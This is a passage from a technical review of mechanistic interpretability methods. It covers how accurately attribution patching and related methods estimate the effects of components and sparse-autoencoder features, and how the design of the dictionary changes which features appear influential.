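The improvement is large wherever attribution does badly, though relevance propagation's estimates are still mediocre in the largest model, Qwen2 7B. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tested SAE features, repeating part of Marks and colleagues' work on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Circuits found with relevance propagation were about as faithful as those found with ten-point integrated gradients, and relevance propagation took no more compute than plain attribution. This makes it an attractive default for screening features, though the evidence is limited to one small model and one grammatical task.

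### Estimating the error from curvature

It would help to know in advance which attributions to distrust. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, approach this by expanding the error. Let δ now be the vector that an intervention adds to a component's activation, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to that activation. Then

actual change in M = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

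The attribution estimate is g·δ, so the other two terms make up its error. If the curvature doesn't vary too sharply, the remainder shrinks with the cube of the edit's size. Calculating all of H would be impractical, but the formula uses only the product Hδ, which a second backward pass computes by differentiating g·δ. The whole calculation takes about three times as long as attribution.

Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of the second-order term relative to the estimate:

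reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2|g·δ|)

A high score means an unreliable estimate, despite the score's name. If attribution gives 0.2 and the second-order term is 0.15, the score is 0.75, and the attribution may be wrong by about three quarters of its size. The smooth saturation example above has a score of 2.5, so the method would rightly flag it. When the estimate is exactly zero, as with M = min(f, 1) at f = 2, the formula would divide by zero. Zhang and Wang count the score as infinite in that case, so the method flags that component too.

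However, a small change to the example makes the score misleading. Let M = min(f, 1) + 0.01f. At f = 2 the attribution is 0.02, but removing the feature lowers M by 1.02. The curvature at f = 2 is still zero, so the reliability score is zero, the best possible value. Zhang and Wang assume that M is smooth, which excludes this kink, but a smooth curve that bends only far from the current value of f would cause the same problem.

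In Pythia-410M, a score above 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose attribution was off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large, which is acceptable if the next step is to test them.

Zhang and Wang also tried to predict the error from the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, but this made the estimates much worse. The curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times as large as the neuron's own and had almost no correlation with it. Most of the error apparently comes from how later layers respond to the change, and they argue that this is why AtP* doesn't correct enough. On attention heads in Pythia-410M, their version of AtP* lowered the median error from 4.4% to 2.9%, and the second-order correction lowered it to 1.0%. But they wrote that version themselves, and their description of GradDrop doesn't match the original procedure,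 so the comparison is weak evidence against AtP*.

### How much the correction helps

The second-order correction reduced the median relative error by 72% to 90% across all attention heads and by 56% to 67% across all neurons measured before their activation function. For neurons measured after that function, attribution was already accurate to within a few percent, and the correction hardly changed the estimates.

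The estimates are less accurate for important components. The next table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest actual effects, as a share of the range of effects. The name task is the one about John and Mary, and the factual task asks the model to complete statements of fact.

| Model and task | Attribution | Second-order correction | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
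| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

In Pythia-410M the edits were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. On facts, most of the error remained even with five steps. The figure for Gemma is odd because integrated gradients with ten points had almost the same error there, 40.6%. Both methods should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so they shouldn't agree with each other while being so far from the measured effects. The path may contain abrupt changes that both methods miss, or the measured effects may differ from the calculated ones in some other way.

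The second-order correction can bring a head's rank closer to the one patching gives, as it does for head 4.11 in GPT-2 Small, which detects repeated words. Patching gives this head an effect of 0.765 on the name task and ranks it 7th of 144 heads. Attribution estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so the screening would have flagged it.

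The amount of compute the correction needs depends on how researchers run it. In their accuracy comparisons, Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head, more than the single forward pass that exact patching takes. They also describe a version that handles all components together in two backward passes. This version is fast enough to be useful, but it mixes each component's correction with its interactions with all the others. For example, if two features are each sufficient for the output, so that M = f_1 + f_2 − f_1f_2, and both are at 1, removing either one alone changes nothing, but the joint calculation assigns each a loss of 0.5. Like integrated gradients, the joint version is informative about removing everything at once.

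Zhang and Wang tested the correction mainly on heads and neurons, but an appendix covers SAE features at two layers of GPT-2 Small. On 50 prompts from the name task, about 2,500 features per layer had a measurable effect. The correction cut the average error by 81% at one layer and 86% at the other, but there was little to correct, because plain attribution already had a correlation above 0.999 with exact patching. This supports Nanda's observation that attribution works best for small pieces of a model. For the whole residual stream of the same model, the median error was 42%. A few features with large effects can dominate a correlation, though, so the high correlation for SAE features doesn't guarantee that attribution correctly ranks those with moderate effects.

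Zhang and Wang leave the curvature of the SAE's encoder to later work. This curvature matters for circuits that connect features at different layers, because an earlier feature acts on a later one through the later SAE's encoder, whose activation function has a kink that a second-order correction can miss. Ordinary ablation is unaffected because it doesn't use the encoder again after the edit.

### Learning the errors from a few measurements

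*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) estimates attribution errors from a small sample. On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. The method, Guided-AP, patches a few components with high attributions and a few with low ones, and subtracts each one's attribution from its measured effect to get the error. It then adds the median error to the attribution of every unmeasured component. If the errors in the sample are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.4, each unmeasured component gets an extra 0.02, and the outlier doesn't affect the correction. Guided-AP uses the rest of its patching budget to measure the components with the largest attributions exactly.

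In Gemma 2 9B, with 256 measurements per 14,336-neuron layer, Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time only on patching the neurons with the largest attributions. It also helped in Qwen3 14B and 32B. But in Gemma, both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. A shared correction mostly improves the estimates for the many neurons with small effects, so it helps little in finding the most important ones.

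The method can also use errors measured on earlier prompts to correct its estimates on new ones, because a component's errors tend to recur within a task. On factual prompts, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, without exact measurements on the new prompts. But on the name task in Qwen2.5 7B, the learned corrections raised the error by 52%, and on subject-verb agreement they had no clear benefit. Where the corrections helped, it would take roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the initial measurements used.

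Guided-AP's creators suggest testing it on SAE features, but nobody has done so yet. It should probably be applied only to active features, because attribution is already exact for zero-ablating inactive ones, and a shared correction would introduce errors there.

### Agreement varies between models

Attribution may agree closely with exact patching in one model but not in another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared the two methods in two robot models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. They changed the robot's instructions, such as by swapping "left" and "right", then restored the original attention output at one layer and measured the change in the model's error in predicting the robot's movements. The correlation between the two methods was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5.

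Prompts with swapped directions caused some of the disagreement. At four layers of π0.5, attribution predicted a tiny positive effect, but patching had a strongly negative one. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that a threshold or saturation may be the cause. But removing these prompts raised the rank correlation only from 0.097 to 0.251, so attribution was unreliable for other changes too. It was especially unreliable in early layers, perhaps because errors build up as a change passes through more of the network.

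These edits replaced a whole layer's attention output, a much larger change than removing one feature, so the results don't show that attribution would fail for SAE features in π0.5. Gradients did predict the direction of most single-feature ablations in Guo and colleagues' language models. Still, the π0.5 results are a reason not to assume that attribution works in a model where nobody has checked it against interventions.

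### Whether ablation is a fair standard

Different interventions can also give conflicting results, although ablation and patching have so far been treated as the correct answer. In the invented example with three features, zero ablation and mean ablation could lead to opposite conclusions about which features mattered.

Mean ablation and zero ablation can also set a feature to a value it never takes. If a feature is 0 on half of all prompts and 10 on the rest, mean ablation sets it to 5. If a feature always lies between 8 and 12, zero ablation sets it far outside that range. Later layers were not trained on such values, so a drop in performance may show only that the model handles unfamiliar activations poorly. Kramár and colleagues therefore define a component's effect by patching in its value from another real prompt. Even then, the patched value may appear alongside activations it never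 normally occurs with, and the result depends on the choice of prompt.

The choice of intervention also affects how accurate attribution appears to be. For attention heads in GPT-2 on the name task, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 4.9% when they compared attribution with patching from another prompt, and 13.2% when they compared it with zero ablation. In Pythia-410M, the error was higher for patching (13.3%) than for zero ablation (9.4%). Sarkar and Deka report a wider gap, with attribution correlating at 0.838 with patching and 0.36 with zero ablation.

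An ablation can also understate a feature's contribution, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss. If a feature directly adds 3 to M, and a later head responds to its removal by adding 2, ablating the feature lowers M by only 1. The direct effect of 3 is the better answer for explaining how the model produced its output, while 1 is better for predicting what would happen without the feature.

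Large effects are no more reliable as evidence than small ones. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, study methods that learn a direction in the model's state and replace only the part of the state along it. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, replacing one learned direction changed the model's verdict on a film review three times as much as replacing the entire input. They prove that, to first order, the effects of replacing perpendicular parts add up to the effect of replacing the whole. So if the whole has an effect of 1 and one part has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of −2. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of the whole rather than to maximize their own.

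The same thing could happen when someone searches a large dictionary for the features with the largest ablation effects. The search would favour features whose influence the rest of the state normally cancels, such as those Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2.

A gradient avoids some of these problems because it is computed at a state the model reached on a real prompt. When attribution and ablation disagree, the ablation may be the misleading one, particularly if it moves a feature far outside its normal range. But a gradient can't show the effect of a large change, which is what we need to know to claim that a feature was necessary for an output. The best evidence available for that claim is an intervention that replaces the feature's activation with a realistic value.

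### Screening, flagging and confirming

Researchers can use attribution to decide which interventions to run. Zhang and Wang recommend screening every component with attribution, flagging the doubtful estimates and correcting only those. On the name task in GPT-2, this gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every estimate with 28% of the computation. For SAE features, it makes sense to ablate the flagged features instead of correcting their estimates, since each ablation takes a single forward pass.

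A prompt of 100 tokens with 300 active features at each token has 30,000 candidates. Screening should multiply each feature's gradient by the feature's distance from the baseline that the later intervention will use to get its attribution. The gradient alone is a poor screen, as it was in Tiwari and colleagues' ablations. One might then remove false positives by ablating the 200 candidates with the largest attributions, which takes 200 forward passes.

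False negatives need more attention. Features worth ablating to check for them include those with high reliability scores, those with high activations but almost no attribution, and those that feed into an attention head whose weights are close to 0 or 1. Relevance propagation is a second check that takes little compute, and a feature that ranks high on it but low on attribution is also worth ablating.

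Testing a random sample of the remaining candidates then gives a rough limit on what the screening missed. Kramár and colleagues do something similar with random subsets, which also lets them put an upper bound on the size of the missed effects. If 300 randomly chosen features all have negligible effects, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rest have larger effects. But a sample can easily miss a few important features, as with those left off an activation-based shortlist.

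Finally, ablating all the seemingly unimportant features in one run tests for redundancy. In the example with M = min(f_1 + f_2, 1), both features would seem unimportant in every earlier test, but this run would lower M by 1. Such a large edit may also disturb the model for other reasons, so a drop in M calls for further tests before concluding that features are redundant. Those tests can ablate smaller groups of features, using several different random divisions because a division that separates the two redundant features would again show no effect.

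## How the choice of dictionary changes the result

A high score on any of these checks depends on the SAE as well as the model. The checks, whether they use gradients or ablations, can score only the features that the SAE has learned. And if two SAEs divide up the same model activations differently, a test of use may rank different features highest in each.

### Influential features that the dictionary leaves out

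In the invented example where the SAE had room for only one direction, it kept feature 1 and dropped feature 2, the only one that mattered for the output. An attribution test on that SAE would give feature 1 a score of 0 and the error term, which contains feature 2, a score of 6. The test would correctly show that the SAE is missing something important, but it wouldn't identify feature 2.

A dictionary can also miss rare features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations by adding up features from a known list of 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were active thousands of times as often as others. They then trained four types of SAE, each with the correct number of features and sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered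 only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, a TopK autoencoder, recovered 43%. These activations didn't come from a model, so the experiment can't show how many of the missing features would have influenced an output. But a feature that is rare in the text can still determine the output when it occurs.

### Training an SAE on the model's output

One remedy is to train the SAE to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, call the result an end-to-end SAE. They replace the residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model without changing its weights, and train the SAE to make this quantity small:

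KL(ŷ, y) + λ (f_1 + … + f_n)

Here y is the original model's probability distribution over the next token, and ŷ is the distribution when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. The KL divergence between them is 0 if they are identical and positive otherwise. Since the formula has no term for reconstruction error, representing a direction that no later layer uses does not reduce the SAE's loss.

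Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that did about equally little damage to the model's predictions.

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Features active on any test text | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, also matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

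The ordinary SAE needed about two and a half times as many active features as the end-to-end SAE. Giving ordinary SAEs twice as much training data or a larger dictionary hardly helped. This suggests that many of the features active on a token in an ordinary SAE have little effect on the output. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

However, a reconstruction can produce the right output through computations the model doesn't normally use. On tokens after the first, the end-to-end reconstruction was on average 31% as long as the original vector, compared with 92% for the ordinary SAE. Normalization removes much of this difference from the next layer's input, but whatever later layers add to the residual stream now makes up a larger share of it. End-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different features, although they preserved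 the output about equally well. A feature with a high attribution in one of these SAEs may therefore affect the output when that SAE is inserted but have no role in the original model.

The SAE in the last row of the table addresses this problem. Its training objective adds a term for the squared error in the activations of all later layers. Those activations were about as close to the originals as with the ordinary SAE, and the features were similar across seeds. This version looks like the better choice for testing whether a model uses its features, even though it needs somewhat more active features than the pure end-to-end SAE.

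### Choosing active features by gradient

Olmo and colleagues keep the usual reconstruction objective but change how the SAE chooses its active features. In their perturbation experiment, the first-order estimate predicted the change in the model's loss much better than the size of the perturbation did, especially in later layers and for small perturbations. They therefore added the gradient to a TopK autoencoder. If z_i is the encoder's value for feature i and g is the gradient of the model's loss, their gradient SAE keeps the k features with the highest values of

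z_i (1 + β |g·d_i|)

and rebuilds x from their unmodified values z_i. They set β to 100,000 because the sensitivities are tiny, typically around 0.000025 at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. Suppose one feature has a value of 10 and a sensitivity of 0, and another has a value of 2 and a sensitivity of 0.00005. Their scores are 10 and 2 × (1 + 5) = 12, so the weaker but more influential feature comes first. An ordinary TopK autoencoder would choose the other one.

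At the same sparsity, reconstructions from gradient SAEs damaged the model's predictions slightly less than those from ordinary TopK autoencoders. Gradient SAEs had a larger advantage in steering. Olmo and colleagues used the logit lens to find the tokens that each feature's direction promotes, added the direction to the residual stream in arbitrary contexts, and measured how much more probable those tokens became. The average increase was over five times as large for gradient SAEs. The most effective features were about equally strong in both types, but gradient SAEs had fewer features that did nothing, as one would hope from this kind of training. Human raters found the features of both types about equally easy to interpret.

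The steering test would miss features that work mainly through later layers, and it measures sensitivity, not use.

Gradient selection also changes what an activation means. The loss depends on the next token in the text, so whether a feature is active on one token depends partly on a token the model has not yet seen. Because the selection already uses the gradient, ranking these features by activation no longer depends on activations alone. A comparison of activation and gradient rankings on such an SAE would be hard to interpret.

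### Whether output-trained features have stronger effects

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested how strongly the model's output responds to feature directions from the SAEs that Braun and colleagues had trained. At each of about two million tokens, they picked a feature that was not active in the passage, added its decoder direction at various lengths, and measured the KL divergence between the original and changed predictions. Among SAEs with about 30 active features per token, pure end-to-end features had the weakest effects. Features from the SAE that also matches later layers had weaker effects than ordinary features when the added direction was short and similar effects when it was long. If end-to-end training finds the directions that the model uses, one might expect its features to have stronger effects than these.

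Lee and Heimersheim had expected the opposite. They attribute the result to end-to-end features pointing in more evenly spread directions, while GPT-2 is most sensitive along the directions in which its activations normally vary. Their random baselines support the claim about GPT-2's sensitivity. Uniformly random directions had weaker effects than the features of any SAE they tested, but random directions drawn to match how real activations vary had much stronger effects, at least as strong as those of some SAEs' features. An SAE feature may therefore have a stronger effect than a uniformly random direction only because it points where activations usually vary.

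The result is only limited evidence against end-to-end SAEs. All the features tested were inactive, so the experiment measured the model's sensitivity to features, not its use of them. Braun and colleagues had shown that a small number of active features is enough to preserve the output, which is a different claim. Matching the SAEs by number of active features also disadvantages the end-to-end ones, as Lee and Heimersheim acknowledge. In every type of SAE, features had stronger effects when fewer were active. An ordinary SAE needs about 69 active features to preserve the output as well as an end-to-end SAE does with 27.5, and its features should then have weaker effects than those of the ordinary SAE tested here. If the SAEs were matched by performance instead, the gap might shrink or even reverse.

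### Counting the features a model uses

A larger dictionary contains more features, but the model may not use more of them. Sarkar and Deka's *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* measures how the number of influential features grows with dictionary size. It uses seven SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 to 1,048,576 features and about the same number active per token. For each feature, Sarkar and Deka averaged the absolute attribution over 200 prompts. They set a threshold so that exactly 2% of the smallest SAE's features were above it, then applied it to the other six SAEs.

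| Features in the dictionary | Features above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 |
| 32,768 | 240 |
| 65,536 | 171 |
| 131,072 | 532 |
| 262,144 | 488 |
| 524,288 | 763 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 |

The largest SAE is 64 times the size of the smallest. It has 15.6 times as many features that fire on more than one token in 10,000 (249,566 versus 15,973), but only 4.35 times as many features above the threshold. Sarkar and Deka conclude that larger dictionaries mostly add features that represent the input without affecting the output.

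They explain this by proposing that each layer has a limited number of directions to which the output responds. On a given input, the layer Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the residual stream. The average of JᵀJ over many inputs has one eigenvalue for each of the 2,304 dimensions, which measures how strongly the logits respond along a particular direction. If p_i is the i-th eigenvalue's share of the total, the effective rank is

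exp(−(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + …))

If four directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 97% and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

Calculating the Jacobian exactly would take about 2,300 backward passes per input, so Sarkar and Deka estimated its effective rank from the counts instead. They assumed that the number of features above the threshold levels off at the effective rank κ as the number of features m grows:

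count = κ (1 − e^(−m/τ))

Fitting this curve to the four largest SAEs gave κ ≈ 1,990, or 86% of the layer's dimensions. The 95% confidence interval is 0 to 4,225 by one method and 545 to 5,130 by another. Both extend far beyond 2,304, the largest value the effective rank can take, so the data hardly constrain the estimate. The count also rose by 87% in the last doubling of the dictionary, and shows little sign of levelling off.

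Even a precise fit would not necessarily give the effective rank, because several features can exceed the threshold while pointing in nearly the same direction. In another set of SAEs, where the number of active features per token was not held constant, the count reached 28,801, more than twelve times the number of dimensions. Sarkar and Deka explain that figure partly by features sharing directions, but features could also share directions in their main set. Estimating the average of JᵀJ without an SAE, for example by backpropagating random combinations of the logits on many inputs, would be more convincing because the result would describe the model alone.

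### What the count depends on

The growth in the count depends on the threshold. The count grew 3.1-fold with the threshold at three times its original value, 12.3-fold at 0.3 times, and 21.4-fold at 0.1 times, where it grew faster than the number of firing features. Sarkar and Deka had decided in advance that growth should stay below tenfold for at least four of five thresholds. It stayed below tenfold for three, and they report the test as failed. They argue that the lowest thresholds mostly count noise. An appendix gives growth of 4.0- to 4.7-fold for thresholds from a quarter to four times the original, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

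A larger dictionary may also split one feature into several, which can change how many features pass a fixed threshold even though the model's computation is the same. Braun and colleagues found that an end-to-end SAE had features for the word "by" in a broad range of contexts, while an ordinary SAE had separate features for phrases like "led by", "stop by" and "killed by". Suppose a single feature for "by" has an average attribution of 6 and the threshold is 4. If a larger SAE splits it into two features that are each active on half of the original tokens, each has an average attribution of 3, and the count falls from 1 to 0. If the original attribution were 10, each would have an average of 5, and the count would rise from 1 to 2.

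Sarkar and Deka blame splitting for the dip at 65,536 features. They couldn't test this properly because they had not saved the decoder directions. They do report a measure that needs no threshold, the participation ratio:

(sum of all attributions)² / (sum of their squares)

If n features have equal attributions and the rest have none, this ratio is n. If each of those features splits into two with half the attribution each, the ratio doubles. In the experiment it stayed at about 280 for all the dictionaries, so a few hundred features still accounted for much of the total attribution. This supports the claim that most of the added features have little influence better than the counts do, but the ratio doesn't measure how many directions the output responds to.

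The encoder also affects the count. When Sarkar and Deka replaced the smallest SAE's trained encoder with a random one, the number of features above the threshold rose 9.27-fold, from 328 to 3,040, although the model was unchanged. Nearly every feature fired, and since almost any direction has some effect on the output, many had enough attribution to pass the threshold. Sarkar and Deka take this as a sign that the trained encoder mainly keeps features switched off. The result also means that the count partly measures how selectively the SAE activates its features.

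The result also depends on the type of SAE. In the study, TopK autoencoders suggest that frequently active features are more influential in language models, but the other three designs show the opposite.

Several of the study's other regularities follow from its method. For example, Gemma 2 9B also has exactly 328 features above the threshold because Sarkar and Deka recalculated the threshold so that 2% of its 16,384 features would exceed it. In the smaller model, 336 features exceed the larger model's threshold, which is better evidence that the two models are similar.

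The prompts can matter even more than the dictionary. Sarkar and Deka checked their method against 56 features that Marks and colleagues had found for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. On sentences from that task, the 5% of features with the highest attributions included 55 of the 56. On general text, the top 5% included only about 4% of the 56. Testing only on general text would make most of these features look unused, so a count of the features used in a layer is meaningful only for a particular collection of text.

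### Important features that another training run does not find

A feature can have a large measured effect because of how one SAE happened to divide up the activations. Delisle and Tan trace many such features to massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream that occur mostly on a few tokens, such as the first. In the middle layers of the models they studied, massive activations cause the first principal component to account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

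A TopK autoencoder can represent a signal along this direction, v, in many ways. Suppose the signal has length 10, and u is a direction at right angles to v. One feature pointing along v could reconstruct the signal, but so could two features with these directions:

d_1 = 0.6v + 0.8u

d_2 = 0.6v − 0.8u

With both activations at 8.33, the first feature contributes 5v + 6.67u and the second 5v − 6.67u. The u parts cancel, and the sum is exactly 10v. But if an experimenter ablates the first feature, the stream loses half its signal along v and gains −6.67u, which was never in the model's activations. The resulting damage may have little to do with anything the model represents along u. Another training run could use a different direction in place of u, and its features would then have a cosine of only 0.36 with these.

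Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each top feature at right angles to v. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 7B and two Pythia models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. They also added a penalty on the size of activations. In the example, two features need a total activation of 16.7 where one aligned feature needs 10, so the penalty favors the aligned feature. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of the 50 most important features that another run also found from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction quality.

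Braun and colleagues had seen an early sign of the problem at layer 10 of GPT-2. Their ordinary SAE had a cluster of 593 features that point partly away from the first principal component, while the SAE that also matches later layers had only two features in that cluster. When they replaced the component on every token after the first with its value from another text, the model's output hardly changed, so the ordinary SAE had used hundreds of features to represent a quantity whose exact value barely matters on those tokens.

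The repair subtracts the first principal component before training the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The table shows the percentage of the top 50 features that have a close match in another run, meaning a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with the feature's own is at least 0.7. The "Repaired" columns are for SAEs trained without the component.

| Model | Ranked by ablation | Ranked by ablation, repaired | Ranked by attribution | Ranked by attribution, repaired |
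|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 73.0 | 12.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 94.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 94.5 | 17.0 | 93.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0 | 93.5 | 45.5 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.0 | 94.5 | 16.0 | 46.5 |

For comparison, between 47% and 66% of all features in the ordinary SAEs for these models have a match.

In Gemma 2 9B, the features with the highest attributions are much less reproducible than average, and the repair doesn't fully fix this. Attribution and ablation can therefore lead to different conclusions about which features to trust, even in a model where the ablation ranking is stable. Delisle and Tan add up absolute attributions over all tokens, which gives high scores to very active features even if their effects largely cancel. Signed attributions for a specific answer, such as those Shu and colleagues used, might be more stable.

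Researchers who already have an SAE can exclude from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine with the first principal component is 0.01 or more. This removes less than 4% of the active features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 have a match in another run. The new top features have smaller effects. In GPT-2, ablating one raises the loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50, so much of the apparent importance at the top of the ranking came from how the SAE represented one direction.

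Setting features to zero also causes part of the problem. Delisle and Tan instead tried a more realistic intervention, replacing a feature's activation with another positive value from its normal range. This helped a great deal in GPT-2, where 83% of the top 50 features had a match without any repair, but much less in Pythia-1.4B, where only 27.5% did.

Reproducible features don't always control behaviour. Delisle and Tan chose five features from each top 50 and changed their activations to try to switch the model between "is" and "are". This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen2.5 7B with the original ranking, and it worked 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of the time, respectively, with the filtered ranking. In Gemma 2 2B, it worked about 64% of the time with either ranking. A feature can also recur in every run because it is common in the training text, as Heimersheim's imagined feature for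 Wikipedia citations might. Training a second SAE is a good way to find artefacts of a particular run, but it can't show that the model uses the features that remain.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual evaluations can distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one. They fixed the decoder directions at random values in one version and the encoder directions in another, and trained only the rest of the SAE. In a third version, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

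The researchers scored the SAEs on how much variance they explain, how well the single best feature predicts a concept, and how well the features support causal editing. In the editing test, they learned which feature values to copy from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. These are the scores at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B for BatchTopK, a variant of the TopK autoencoder.

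| SAE | Variance explained | Concept prediction | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automatically generated labels were also nearly as accurate for the soft-frozen SAE (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these tests can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment about SAEs.

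The soft-frozen SAE is less random than its name suggests. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to it. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can still change a soft-frozen direction a lot. The fully frozen versions are cleaner baselines, and they do worse on editing. The editing score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above that level, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder only 0.05. At layer 19, every version scores between 0.49 and 0.52, probably because none of them could edit the facts, so these similar scores probably don't show that random features are as good as learned ones.

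Even so, an SAE with random, frozen encoder directions passes causal editing, an intervention test, to some extent, because a search over tens of thousands of features can find a combination that works. Passing therefore shows that the model responds to that combination, but not that it computes with the individual features. Concept prediction is a weaker test of use because it relies only on activations, and the frozen decoder came within 0.03 of the fully trained SAE on it.

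Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the frozen versions alongside any new SAE, with the same data and settings, and reporting the gap on each test. They didn't apply this to attribution, but Sarkar and Deka ran a rough equivalent. When they replaced the decoder directions of their smallest SAE with random ones, the number of features above their threshold fell only from 328 to 225. When they instead shuffled the learned directions among the features, it fell to 170. The learned pairing of activations with directions makes a difference, but more than half of the features this test counts as used could have come from an SAE with the wrong directions.
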